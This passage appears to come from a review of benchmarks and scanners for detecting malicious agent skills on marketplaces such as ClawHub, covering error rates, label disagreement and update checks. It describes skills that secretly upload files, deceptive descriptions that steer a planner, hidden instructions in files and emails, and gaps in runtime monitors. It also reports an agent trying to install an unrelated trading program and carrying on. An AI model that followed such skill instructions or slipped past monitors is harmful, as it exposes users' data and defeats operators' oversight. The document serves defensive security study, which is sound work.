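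An accurate record of what a skill did may not settle whether it is malicious. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, describe a PowerPoint skill that tells the agent to run a "backup" script after editing a presentation. The script uploads the file to a fixed outside server. A sandbox would record the upload, but an honest backup service uploads files too. To call it theft, a reviewer must also consider what the skill told the user and who controls the server. Zhao and colleagues used both manual review and runtime tests to confirm 627 malicious skills among 66,157 from ClawHub.

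Yang, Ying and colleagues also reviewed the 157 skills in MaliciousAgentSkillsBench that had been confirmed as malicious by their behaviour. They upheld 95 as malicious and judged 34 benign. The other 28 were either risky but not hostile or unclear in their intent. The new labels come from manual review, so they don't prove the original ones wrong. But the two sets of labels differ on 62 of the 157 skills, so deciding whether a skill is malicious still takes judgement even after it has been run.

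### SkillVetBench and its perfect score

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, combine reading and running in a system called SkillVetBench. They tested it on 100 ClawHub skills, 78 malicious and 22 benign. A language model first reads each skill and rates five risks from 0 to 3. The system combines the ratings into a score out of ten:

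score = (2F + 1.5D + 1.5I + 2B + 2C) / 2.7

F is how easily outside text could redirect the skill, D is how sensitive its data is, I is how hard its actions are to undo, B is how widely harm could spread, and C is how much more dangerous the skill becomes alongside others. A score of 4 or more makes a skill at least "suspicious". Only a sandbox record of harmful behaviour can change the verdict to "malicious".

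A record of what a skill did in a sandbox can give a reviewer much more confidence to act than a warning about risky commands. One skill was advertised as a tool for updating other skills. When testers asked it for a routine version check, the agent tried to install an unrelated trading program. The installation failed only for lack of administrator rights, and the agent carried on for another seven minutes.

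Hossain and colleagues report that SkillVetBench missed none of the 78 malicious skills and flagged none of the 22 benign ones, but they count a "suspicious" verdict as a catch. The tool called only six of the 78 "malicious" and the other 72 "suspicious". Only ten of the 100 skills qualified for the sandbox, because both the language model and an existing marketplace scanner had to flag a skill first. The perfect score therefore comes mostly from reading the skills rather than running them, and the sandbox can't catch an attack that the existing scanners missed.

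The score also measures how dangerous a skill could be, which is different from whether its author is hostile. A legitimate skill that emails customers, rated F = 2, D = 2, I = 3, B = 1 and C = 2, would score 6.5 and count as suspicious. Some of the sandbox evidence has the same problem. In one case, an agent scheduled ten recurring jobs within 29 seconds, but only after the testers had given it hostile prompts. This shows that someone could abuse the skill, but it is weak evidence of what the author intended.

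The labels came from ClawHub's own review system, so they are not independent of the marketplace scanners in the comparison. The choice of language model also matters a great deal. When Hossain and colleagues tried four models as the judge, the models flagged 35%, 43%, 78% and 95% of skills as vulnerable. If they used the same 100 skills each time, the model that flagged 95% must have wrongly flagged at least 17 of the 22 benign ones, the model that flagged 35% must have missed at least 43 of the 78 malicious ones, and only the model that flagged 78% could have classified every skill correctly.

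Even if every label is right, 22 benign skills are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly rejects up to 12.7% of benign skills could plausibly make no errors on a test of that size. VirusTotal flagged two of the same 22 skills and ClawHub's own scanner flagged one, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

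## The view that every stage from admission to tool call needs its own test

A malicious skill in a library causes harm only if an agent finds it among the other skills, chooses it for a task and carries out its instructions. Its publisher may also change it at any time. Supporters of stage-by-stage testing want a separate error rate for each of these steps. They object to relying on end-to-end tests, which record only whether an attack ended in harm.

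If 95 of 100 malicious skills do no harm in an end-to-end test, the scanner may have rejected all 95, or it may have admitted some that were stopped later. The agent may never have chosen those skills or may have refused their instructions, or a monitor may have blocked their tool calls. The company needs to know which happened, because if the agent's refusals are making up for a weak scanner, a change of model could remove that protection.

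### How a single score can mislead

Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the emails, files and databases an agent reads. A flaw in the test software kept 39 of the benchmark's 43 attacks from reaching the agent, but the software still counted all 43 as trials. It also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's own task required that tool. When Shaw checked what the agent had actually done with the tool in 258 recorded runs, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% (56 runs) to 1.2% (three runs).

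Both flaws can affect a test of skill vetting. If an agent never loads a malicious skill, an end-to-end test counts the result as a success for whatever defence was switched on. Shaw's corrected software therefore records each tool call, its arguments and which defence, if any, blocked it, so that readers can tell a blocked attack from one that the agent never attempted.

*Harness Matters*, a study of agents that browse the web, uses a measure that separates the stages. *Harness Matters* (2026) defines it, in effect, as

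conditional defence rate at stage j = attacks stopped at stage j / attacks not stopped before stage j

The calculation leaves out attacks that failed only because the agent was not capable of carrying out the task. If the first stage stops 60 of 100 attacks and the second stops 20, the second has stopped 20% of all attacks but half of those that reached it. The second stage's rate still depends on the first, because it was tested only on the 40 attacks that the first let through.

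Scanners also work in stages. In Cisco's scanner, the language model can add findings to those of the pattern rules, or raise their severity, but can't remove any. In NVIDIA's SkillSpector, a second pass by the model can discard findings from the rules and from the first pass. Yang, Ying and colleagues traced false admissions through several scanners and found three causes. Either no rule matched the attack, the scanner found the malicious behaviour but rated it too mild to block, or the model identified the threat but then classified it as harmless or outside its scope. Writing more rules would fix only the first problem. The team used its analysis of false admissions and false alarms to rewrite the prompts of Skill Vetter, and the scanner's average F1 rose in eight of nine test settings.

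Good results at one stage may not carry over to another. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' *SkillLifeBench* (2026), two models tied at 82.0% on run-time tasks but scored 96.7% and 56.7% on tasks that involved choosing and managing skills.

### How SkillSec-Eval divides the problem

Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, built a framework called SkillSec-Eval that tests five stages separately. It describes a skill as a tuple, meaning an ordered list of parts:

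S = (M, W, P, T, V)

M is the descriptive metadata, such as the skill's name and description. W is the workflow, which may be instructions, code or both. P is the set of permissions the skill requests, T the tools it uses, and V its origin and version history.

The division is useful because each stage works with different parts of the skill. At admission, a reviewer can compare M, W and P, and might notice that a skill advertised as a local spreadsheet tool would contact the internet. At retrieval, search software uses the metadata to find skills relevant to a request. At selection, a model called the planner chooses one of these skills using M and P, but not W. A false description can therefore lead the planner to choose the wrong skill without any change to the code. At execution, a monitor checks what W does with T. After an update, the framework compares the new version of the whole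 tuple with the old one.

Many company skills would not fit this scheme neatly because the SKILL.md format has no dependable permission list. A company would have to write P itself or have software infer it from the instructions. Permission checks that work in SkillSec-Eval may therefore have little permission data to use elsewhere.

Badhe and colleagues collected 327 benign skills from the SkillsMP marketplace, in 15 categories of enterprise work such as customer management, cloud costs and container security. Each category has 20 to 25 skills with overlapping functions, so that a malicious skill competes with realistic alternatives. Their framework distinguishes three tiers of attacker, but they don't break down the main error rates by tier.

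The team generated different attacks for each stage. This isolates each stage, but it means the stages' error rates can't simply be multiplied to get the chance that an attack succeeds from start to finish.

### The admission test

Badhe and colleagues used six classes of attack to compare three sets of checks at admission:

| Checks at admission | Malicious skills admitted | Benign skills rejected |
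|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 52.9% | 0% |
| Language-model review only | 42.9% | 20% |
| Both | 7.9% | 20% |

The rules verify signatures, file fingerprints, version numbers and permissions, and search the instructions for dangerous patterns. The language model reads the description, permissions and instructions, then outputs one word, SAFE or MALICIOUS. When both checks are used, a skill must pass both.

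If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, about 23% of malicious skills would pass both (0.529 × 0.429). Only 7.9% did, so the checks must tend to miss different attacks. The test's design partly explains this. The model's prompt contains no signature or file fingerprint, so the model can't catch a skill whose only fault is a forged signature, while the rules are poor at spotting deceptive descriptions. The combined rate therefore depends on how many attacks of each kind the testers included, and a company facing mostly deceptive descriptions would get less help from the rules.

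Badhe and colleagues report these rates but not the number of skills tested. If every set of checks was tested on the same malicious skills, the smallest number of skills that fits all three admission rates is 140, of which 74, 60 and 11 would have been admitted.

Eleven admissions out of 140 separate attacks would give a 95% interval of about 4% to 14%. But if the 140 is the total from several runs on a smaller set of attacks, the interval should be wider, because repeating a test shows how consistent a scanner is but adds no new attacks.

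The false-rejection rate of 20.0% is even harder to judge. Badhe and colleagues had 327 benign skills, but the rate can't come from a single test of all of them, because 65 rejections would be 19.9% and 66 would be 20.2%. The smallest test that could give 20% is one rejection among five skills, with an interval of about 0.5% to 72%. With 20 rejections among 100 skills, the interval would be about 13% to 29%.

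A test of another scanner that combines rules with a language model gave similar rates. Yang, Ying and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner with the model Qwen3.6 on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. It missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of the benign ones. A false-rejection rate near 20% is therefore plausible for such scanners, but this test can't confirm the SkillSec-Eval figure, which comes from a different scanner and different skills.

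### Retrieval and selection

To test retrieval, Badhe and colleagues ran 440 requests and counted how often the five skills returned by the search included at least one malicious skill. Depending on the type of attack, this happened for 32% to 93% of requests without a filter and 8% to 27% with one. In the selection test, the planner chose the malicious skill in 5% to 46% of cases before the team cleaned up the descriptions and in 0% to 9% afterwards. False claims of official approval were the most effective attack on the planner, and direct instructions to it were the least effective.

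Some of the retrieval figures contradict each other. For one type of attack, at least one malicious skill reportedly appeared in 46.6% of searches, yet the average number of malicious skills per search was 0.38. If 46.6% of searches returned one or more, the average must be at least 0.466. The figures for a second type of attack, 61.1% and 0.42, have the same problem. It is also unclear which planner was used, because the description of the set-up names Gemini 3.1 Pro and the results name Gemini 1.5 Flash, a much older model. The direction of the results is plausible, but a company shouldn't use the exact rates to choose a filter.

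Companies already have a reason to test selection, because even an honest skill can be chosen at the wrong time. Anthropic advises administrators to check whether each skill activates for the right requests and whether adding it makes the agent worse at using the others. It asks authors for three to five test requests per skill. Those are enough to find a badly written description, but a skill that passes all five could still fail on as many as 45% of similar requests.

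### The execution test

In SkillSec-Eval's execution test, a monitor checks whether each tool call is permitted before it runs. It also uses taint tracking, which marks sensitive data and follows it from one step to the next. The monitor blocks any call that would send marked data somewhere it shouldn't go.

Badhe and colleagues tested three classes of attack: unauthorised tool calls, sensitive data being sent where it shouldn't go, and combinations of skills that are harmless individually but harmful together. The monitor reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 23%.

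The monitor also intercepted 87% of policy violations. This figure and the 23% can add up to more than 100% because the first counts forbidden operations and the second counts attacks that reached their goal, and an attack may involve several operations. The monitor tracked sensitive data correctly in 66.67% of cases. Badhe and colleagues attribute its failures to its tracking of exact text, which a language model does not always preserve.

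These overall figures have the weakness that stage-by-stage testing is supposed to remove, because the paper doesn't give a separate rate for each class of attack. It also doesn't give the number of attacks tested. A monitor that stopped every unauthorised tool call but missed most data leaks could have the same overall rate as one that missed a few attacks of every kind, but a company worried about data theft would much prefer the second monitor.

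The results also lack a false-block rate. They appear to cover only harmful workflows, so a monitor that blocked every tool call would have had a perfect score. The admission test did measure false rejections, but a company can't tell from the execution results whether its agents could still work with the monitor running.

One defence in Shaw's experiments was a second language model that judged each tool call against the user's request. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the agent, this defence stopped no more attacks than the agent did without it, and the agent failed to use all the tools it needed in 11.5% of the 52 harmless tasks. Only one of the 43 attacks had succeeded without any defence, so the test had little chance of showing a benefit. Shaw acknowledges that the test was too small to rank the defences.

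Tests can also overcount false blocks. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, agents with no defence at all appeared to have a high false-rejection rate, because the software counted failures caused by missing files and the models' own mistakes as false rejections. A tester can avoid this by first running the harmless tasks without the monitor, then counting only the additional failures that the monitor causes.

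An execution test does not need an admission stage. For example, the network gate in *RuntimeTickets* (2026) works the same way whichever registry supplied the skill.

Badhe and colleagues acknowledge that all five experiments took place in a controlled environment, and that real libraries may be much larger and contain skills in many formats. They also leave out attacks that don't come from skills, such as jailbreaks and malicious instructions from users.

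### Testing updates as well as new skills

A scan applies to one version of a skill, and the next version may differ substantially. Anthropic advises companies to give every update the same full security review as a new deployment, and to pin the version that production agents use. If an API request doesn't specify a version, the agent gets the latest one, so a new version uploaded by anyone in the same workspace takes effect at once. Anthropic's scanner checks each new version in the Claude apps, even if an administrator overrode its verdict on an earlier one, but it does not check skills uploaded through the API. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) similarly treats any skill that an agent has edited as a new one that needs verification before the next session.

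An update test needs pairs of versions of a skill, some with harmless changes and some with malicious ones. SkillSec-Eval sends each new version back through admission. Rules check the publisher and the software packages the skill imports. The framework then converts the old and new instructions into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and rejects the update if the two vectors are too far apart.

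The library accepted every malicious update when it had no checks. Adding checks caught 92.5% of them but also rejected 37% of benign updates. The smallest sample that would give 92.5% is 40 malicious updates with three missed, which would put the false-admission rate between about 2% and 20%. In a library of 200 skills that each have two benign updates a month, a 37% false-rejection rate would mean 148 wrongful rejections monthly.

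The paper gives results for only one operating point. A looser threshold would reject fewer benign updates but might let through more malicious ones, and a company can't tell from the paper how many more. The distance between two texts is also an imperfect sign of danger. A single harmful sentence may barely change the meaning of a long document, while an honest author's full rewrite may change it a great deal. Badhe and colleagues found that some injected instructions stayed below the threshold and that benign rewriting often exceeded it.

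Whether a company would see a figure near 37% depends on its updates. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, reconstructed the histories of skills on GitHub and found that authors had revised at least 40% of them. Successive versions were typically less than three days apart. Between the first and last versions of 2,608 skills, 55% gained or lost a rule or a step in a procedure. An update check that rejected any such change would block more than half of these revisions.

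Far fewer skills appeared to gain new powers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues detected more shell commands in the last version of 12% of skills and more references to files or folders in 18%. Their software recognised commands and paths only in code formatting and missed many others, so the true shares are probably higher. Even so, a company could reduce its reviewers' work by prioritising updates that add commands, permissions or network destinations. It would still need some check on the prose, since a malicious instruction may add none of these.

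In a study of 84,200 skills, *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) also found frequent small edits, and 83.1% of changes came within a week of the previous one. Among the most actively maintained skills, only 2.44% of the labelled changes were reorganisation. If heavy rewriting caused most of SkillSec-Eval's false rejections, as Badhe and colleagues believe, the 37% false-rejection rate may be too high for everyday updates. The SkillSec-Eval team did not test this, and says that studying longer-term risks would require repository histories beyond the scope of its work. Drawing the benign updates from real histories would give a more useful rate.

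Testers would have to choose those histories carefully. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that most software-engineering skills on ClawHub had never been updated after their first release. Some skills with many versions had been re-released without any real change. A scanner is unlikely to wrongly reject an update that changes nothing, so including many of these updates would make its false-rejection rate look better than it is.

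Comparing scan results before and after an update is another possible test, but existing scanners seem poorly suited to it. Huang and colleagues took 876 edits that developers had made to improve security and scanned each skill before and after:

| Scanner | Fewer serious findings | No change | More serious findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 133 | 633 | 110 |
| Snyk | 95 | 717 | 64 |

The number of serious findings reported by Cisco's scanner rose after the edit almost as often as it fell. Some of the edits may have been ineffective, or the scanners may have missed real improvements. A skill with no serious findings before the edit could not improve on this measure. The results can't separate these explanations, but they show that an unchanged scan result is weak evidence that an update left a skill's security unchanged.

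Some changes to a skill never go through an update check. *SkillHarm* includes attacks in which a skill completes its first task harmlessly but alters its own files, compromising a later task. Because the publisher releases no new version, nothing prompts the library to scan the skill again. Anthropic recommends recording a checksum, a short fingerprint of a skill's files, at review and verifying it at deployment. To catch a skill that changes during use, a company would have to verify the checksum again before each later task.

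## The view that scanner verdicts are evidence and not a gate

The tests described so far mostly score a scanner as if its verdict decided whether a skill is admitted. The operators of ClawHub think no single scanner should decide this. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, argue that each scanner looks for a different kind of risk, so a registry that relied on one would miss whatever that scanner misses. They would weigh a scanner's warning as evidence alongside the skill's stated purpose, its origin and its publisher's record.

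ClawHub takes roughly this approach. When someone publishes a skill, the registry's review system, ClawScan, gives a language model the results of three scanners: VirusTotal, the registry's own pattern rules, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector. The model returns one verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. "Suspicious" means someone should review the skill before trusting it. OpenClaw treats SkillSpector's findings as advisories, which don't block a skill automatically.

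Koc and colleagues published the scanners' results and the final verdicts for 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026. They had expected the scanners to flag many of the same skills.

### How to measure agreement

Suppose two scanners check 100 skills. The first flags 20, the second flags 10, and five skills are on both lists. The usual measure of overlap, called the Jaccard index, divides the skills that both flagged by the skills that at least one flagged:

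5 / (20 + 10 − 5) = 20%

The scanners also agree on the 75 skills that neither flagged, so they give the same answer for 80 of the 100. That sounds impressive, but two scanners that pass most skills will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If their verdicts were independent, both scanners would flag 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of skills and both would pass 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%, so they would agree on 74% by chance. The observed agreement is 80%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

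Both measures can understate agreement. In the example, the overlap could not exceed 50%, because one scanner flags twice as many skills as the other. Kappa tends to fall when nearly everything gets the same label. In *SkillPrivus* (2026), a study of privacy harms in skills, human annotators agreed on 83.4% of judgements, but their average kappa was 0.48, partly because almost every case was acceptable.

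### What the three scanners flagged

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the ClawHub skills. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the registry. The table gives the results for each pair of scanners. The highest possible overlap is the overlap if the scanner with more flags had flagged every skill the other one did.

| Pair | Skills both flagged | Overlap | Highest possible overlap | Kappa |
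|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 9.4% | 15.9% | 0.045 |
| Pattern rules and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 10.4% | 13.5% | 0.082 |
| Pattern rules and VirusTotal | 586 | 6.5% | 84.9% | 0.054 |

No pair overlapped on more than 10.4% of its combined flags, but the low overlap in the two rows with SkillSpector is weaker evidence of disagreement, because SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills, nearly half the registry, while the other two flagged about 5,000 each. It flagged 79% of the skills that the pattern rules flagged, against the 49% expected by chance. SkillSpector also accounts for 26,527 of the 29,153 skills that only one scanner flagged, so the 81.9% mostly reflects how often it issues advisories. The pattern rules and VirusTotal give better evidence, because they flagged similar numbers of skills and had few in common.

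The scanners' results also vary with the final verdict:

| ClawScan verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by pattern rules | Flagged by SkillSpector | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged most of the suspicious skills and very few of the malicious ones, while VirusTotal did the opposite. Koc and colleagues explain that malware usually sits in a skill's bundled files, which antivirus engines inspect, whereas SkillSpector examines instructions and declared capabilities. One skill copies a user's meeting notes to local files using the user's existing login. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but ClawScan called it clean because the skill openly describes what it does.

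If these verdicts are right, any simple gate would have done badly. Rejecting every skill that SkillSpector flagged would have excluded 13,633 clean ones and admitted 192 of the 206 malicious ones. Rejecting every skill that any scanner flagged would have excluded 15,273 clean ones and still admitted 50 malicious ones.

SkillSpector's 6.8% is oddly low, though. If it couldn't detect malware in bundled files, it should still have flagged malicious skills about as often as clean ones. Missing results may be part of the reason, because they count as "not flagged" here. SkillSpector returned no usable result for 1,247 skills, and the published tables don't show how many of those were malicious.

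### The trouble with the registry's labels

GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts, and no person checked them for the published dataset. Koc and colleagues therefore call them silver labels. GPT-5.5 had also received the scanners' results, so comparing those results with its verdicts is partly circular. VirusTotal's 72.8% may show that VirusTotal is good at finding malicious skills, or that GPT-5.5 usually followed VirusTotal's results. SkillSpector's 75.3% has the same problem, and because SkillSpector also uses a language model, it may make some of the same mistakes as GPT-5.5.

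In one sample row on Koc and colleagues' dataset page, the model labeled a skill clean but reported that the skill's files were missing from its workspace. It marked the verdict low-confidence, as it did for 0.4% of all skills. A scanner that also labeled this skill clean would get credit for matching a label that wasn't based on the skill itself.

Koc and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and say they measured agreement, not correctness. But they say the disagreement doesn't reflect deficiencies in the scanners, and their data can't establish that. Low overlap could mean that the scanners are good at finding different risks, or that they make many different mistakes. OpenClaw runs the registry and NVIDIA makes SkillSpector, so both organisations have an interest in the first explanation. The documentation for OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), a public version of the review system, goes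 further. It cites the study as finding that several scanners and a judge work better than any single scanner, which the study did not test.

### Checking the scanners against people

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had two annotators label 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discuss their differences. They decided whether each skill raised a concern that deserved human review, a broader question than whether it was malicious. The results below are weighted to represent the 276 skills from which the sample came.

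| Scanner | Share of skills needing review that it flagged | Share of its flags that people upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61% | 67% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |
| Pattern rules | 22% | 75% |

By this standard, about half of VirusTotal's flags and a third of the language-model scanner's were false alarms, so at least some of the disagreement on ClawHub is ordinary error. The annotators also wanted 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged to be reviewed, and combining the three scanners' warnings would have missed those. The rates may not hold for the whole registry, because the sample includes only the 276 skills that Xiong and Zhang could match exactly to an archive from March 2026.

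Agreement between scanners can also be misleading. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. They also took 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3-based reviewer had rated risky, and compared each skill with the GitHub project around it. Only 15 still looked suspicious.

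This supports the registry operators' argument that context matters, since a skill that deletes cloud servers looks less alarming inside a well-documented project for managing them. It doesn't prove that the other 2,872 cases were harmless. Two reviewers checked 18 of the projects by hand and judged them all benign, but by the 3/n rule, up to one in six could still be harmful. Holzbauer and colleagues also warn that an attacker could build an innocent-looking project around a malicious skill.

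### Malicious and forbidden are different questions

A scanner could identify every malicious skill correctly and still miss skills that break a company's rules. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, tried to measure this gap using the released ClawHub dataset, which then had 66,192 skills. All three scanners and ClawScan had rated 29,257 of these clean. Among the clean skills, Taneja and Weber's software found 705 that contain instructions for an agent to do something many operators would not let it do unattended. Of these, 658 involved downloading code from the internet and running it.

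A typical example is a one-line command that installs a real company's software by downloading a script and running it immediately. The skill's behaviour matches its description, so "clean" is the right verdict. A bank might still forbid the command because nobody there has read the script. Taneja and Weber cite two widely used security standards. The Center for Internet Security's standard allows only authorised scripts to run, and the one from the US standards agency NIST requires organisations to control software installation. Taneja and Weber did not survey operators, so their claim about "many" operators is an inference from these standards.

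Whether a skill is malicious depends mainly on what it does and whether its author is deceiving the user, but a company decides whether to allow an action based on whose computer it runs on, what data is there and who is supervising. A two-person start-up and a bank can reasonably reach different decisions about allowing the same installer, and a registry can't put both into one public verdict. A malicious skill can also work through actions that a company allows, such as sending customer data to its author with an approved email tool.

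The figure of 705 needs some discounting. One publisher supplied 506 of the skills, repeating the same installer line across its catalogue, and the other 199 came from 134 publishers. Taneja and Weber also checked a random sample of 100 by hand and found that their software had wrongly included eight. In one kind of mistake, the downloaded material went to a program that formatted it without running it.

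They then relabelled the same 100 skills for signs of malicious intent, such as hidden code, undisclosed behaviour or data sent to an unrelated server. None of the 92 correctly identified skills showed any. This matters because if many of the 705 had been attacks, the scanners would have missed them. By the 3/n rule, up to about 3% of such skills could still be malicious. But the dominant publisher probably supplied around 70 of the 100, leaving fewer than 30 from other publishers, for whom the limit rises to roughly 10%.

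One person did the labelling by reading the documentation, which Taneja and Weber admit is a poor way to catch a competent attacker. They also work for Pheo, which sells a tool for controlling agents' actions at run time, so they benefit if buyers think scanning leaves a gap. But their basic point doesn't depend on the exact count, because one honest installer that a bank forbids is enough to show that a scanner can correctly label something clean even though it breaches policy.

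A benchmark therefore needs more than one label per skill. Flagging the installer skill is a false alarm if testers label it benign, but passing it is a false admission if they label it by the bank's policy. A company building its own test set could record separately whether each skill is malicious and which restricted actions it calls for. It could then change its policy without relabelling every skill for malice.

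### A company still has to decide

A company that treats verdicts only as evidence must still admit or refuse each skill. That decision will sometimes be wrong, whether it comes from one scanner, a language model that weighs several scanners' verdicts, or a committee. The registry operators' argument is a good reason to measure the error rates of the whole decision as well as those of each scanner.

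OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, a guide for people installing skills from ClawHub, lists four results for a completed audit: "Pass", "Review", "Warn" and "Malicious", which comes with an instruction not to install the skill. A separate risk level describes how much power the skill has, so a useful publishing tool can have a medium risk level without being labelled malicious. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub can also hide a skill or block a version, and it lifts holds that turn out to be false positives.

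OpenClaw also tests proposed changes to its review system on Tencent's SkillTrustBench subset, much as supporters of labelled benchmarks recommend. Its public tool offers the ClawHub dataset as a second benchmark, but this is a weaker test because a scanner scores well by reproducing ClawScan's past verdicts, including the wrong ones.

The evidence behind the registry's verdict has changed since May. ClawHub's *Safety and Operations* described VirusTotal's results as "telemetry" that did not replace the registry's own analysis. The audit guide now lists SkillSpector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard as the outside scanners, but not VirusTotal, which had flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills. A company that relies on ClawHub's verdict therefore can't assume the May results apply to the current system. SkillTrustBench is also a less independent check than it was, because ClawHub now uses a scanner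 from the same company as the benchmark.

Sending doubtful skills to a human reviewer means the scanner doesn't have to either admit or refuse them, but it can create a lot of work. ClawScan classified 37.8% of ClawHub's skills as suspicious. At that rate, a company's reviewers would have to examine 378 of every 1,000 skills submitted. The company would also have to decide how much evidence should trigger a review, which is another choice of operating point.

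A company can also admit a skill with conditions. Taneja and Weber suggest that if a registry marks a skill "suspicious", the company could require human approval for everything the skill makes an agent do. The bank in the earlier example could admit the vendor's skill, block the installer command and have its own staff install the software. Taneja and Weber present their rule as a design and have not measured how well it works.

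## How many skills are malicious depends on the definition

The four views differ first on what the label "malicious" should mean for a test skill. Published estimates of the share of malicious skills range from 0.16% to 46.8%, largely because researchers have counted different things.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026), the study behind MaliciousAgentSkillsBench, counted a skill as malicious only if it had misbehaved in a sandbox and two reviewers judged the abuse intentional. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) looked for 14 risky patterns, regardless of the skill author's intent. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh et al., 2026) scored each skill separately for malicious intent and the damage it could do. In *MalSkills* (2026), two reviewers confirmed 400 of the 620 skills that a scanner had flagged in a collection of about 150,000.

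| Source | What counts | Who or what decided | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Intentional abuse | Sandbox run, then two reviewers | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | Malicious behaviour | Scanner, then two reviewers | 400 of about 150,000 | 0.3% |
| Koc and colleagues | "Malicious" registry verdict | Language model | 206 of 67,453 | 0.3% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Confirmed malicious payload | Scanner, then partial manual review | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
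| Pandey and colleagues | High score for malicious intent | Language model | 206 of 6,309 | 3.3% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | High-severity pattern | Rules and language models | 1,619 of 31,132 | 5.2% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Any critical finding | Scanner | 534 of 3,984 | 13.4% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Any risky pattern | Rules and language models | 8,126 of 31,132 | 26.1% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Any flag on ClawHub | ClawHub's scanners | ClawHub, March 2026 | 46.8% |

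The share of skills counted as malicious can vary almost twentyfold depending on the definition. In about half of the 8,126 skills that Liu, Wang and colleagues flagged, the worst fault was minor, such as not fixing the version of a software package. Another 2,522 had patterns that an honest author might also write, such as sending data to an outside address. The other 1,619 had patterns that the team considered likely signs of malice, such as collecting stored passwords and keys. But the team rated the severity of patterns rather than individual skills, and when they read the 87 riskiest skills, they found clear signs of malicious intent in only 23. If that proportion held for all 1,619, about 1.4% of the collection would be malicious. The true figure is probably lower because the 87 were the worst cases.

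The lowest estimates, by contrast, leave out attacks that nobody confirmed. Liu, Chen and colleagues drew on the same two marketplaces a month later. In sandbox runs of up to 60 seconds each, 762 of the 4,287 skills that static analysis had flagged showed warning signs. The team confirmed 157 of the flagged skills as malicious, and two reviewers read 413 of the other 4,130. They judged 1.9% to be missed attacks and 4.9% to be legitimate security tools, while the other 93.2% had "dormant triggers" that the short runs had not activated. At those rates, counting the missed attacks among all 4,130 would raise the malicious total from 157 to about 235, or 0.24% of the collection. Counting the dormant code as malicious too would raise it to about 4%. Neither estimate covers the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, which the team never ran.

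The 76 payloads are also a minimum, because the team did not have time to review every skill its scanner flagged, according to the same team's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026). Koi's count of 341 at about the same time is compatible with the team's, since 534 of the skills the team scanned had a critical finding.

The total also depends on how copies are counted. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills, 54% of them from one publisher, so counting each publisher's near-identical skills once would cut their estimate by more than half.

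The 46.8% is higher than the rate for either of ClawHub's scanners at the time, so it probably counts skills that at least one of them flagged. Even for one scanner on one registry, the share changes over time, so it means little without a date. VirusTotal alone had flagged 4,421 of 12,213 skills (36%) at that point, but 5,225 of 65,640 (8%) by the end of May, in Koc and colleagues' data. Newer skills may have been safer, or ClawHub may have removed many flagged ones or changed how it recorded the results.

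### Vulnerable, over-permissioned, dual-use, suspicious and malicious

Much of the spread comes from five descriptions that people often treat as one. A skill that backs up files could fit any of them:

| Description | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | An outsider could exploit a mistake in it | It installs the newest version of a package without checking it |
| Over-permissioned | It can do more than its job requires | It can read the whole disk but backs up one folder |
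| Dual-use | Its intended function could help or harm | It copies other users' files, as an investigator might need to |
| Suspicious | The evidence doesn't settle what it is for | It uploads files to a server whose owner is unknown |
| Malicious | Its author means to harm or deceive | It secretly sends the author a copy |

Pandey and colleagues rated 1,621 of their 6,309 skills as high or critical in the damage they could do, but 1,306 of those showed no sign of malicious intent. A company that rejected all 1,621 would catch 315 of the 338 skills that the team's scanner flagged as suspicious or malicious, but it would also reject the other 1,306.

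Dual-use skills are the hardest to count consistently. In the same study, openly published hacking tools made up about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat. Liu, Chen and colleagues excluded penetration-testing tools, which security staff use to attack their own systems, from their count of malicious skills. But ClawHub's review system classified as malicious a browser skill that promotes ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. Koc and colleagues point out that the person who installs such a skill may not be its victim. The registry's 206 malicious skills therefore include at least one that a study of attacks on users might leave out.

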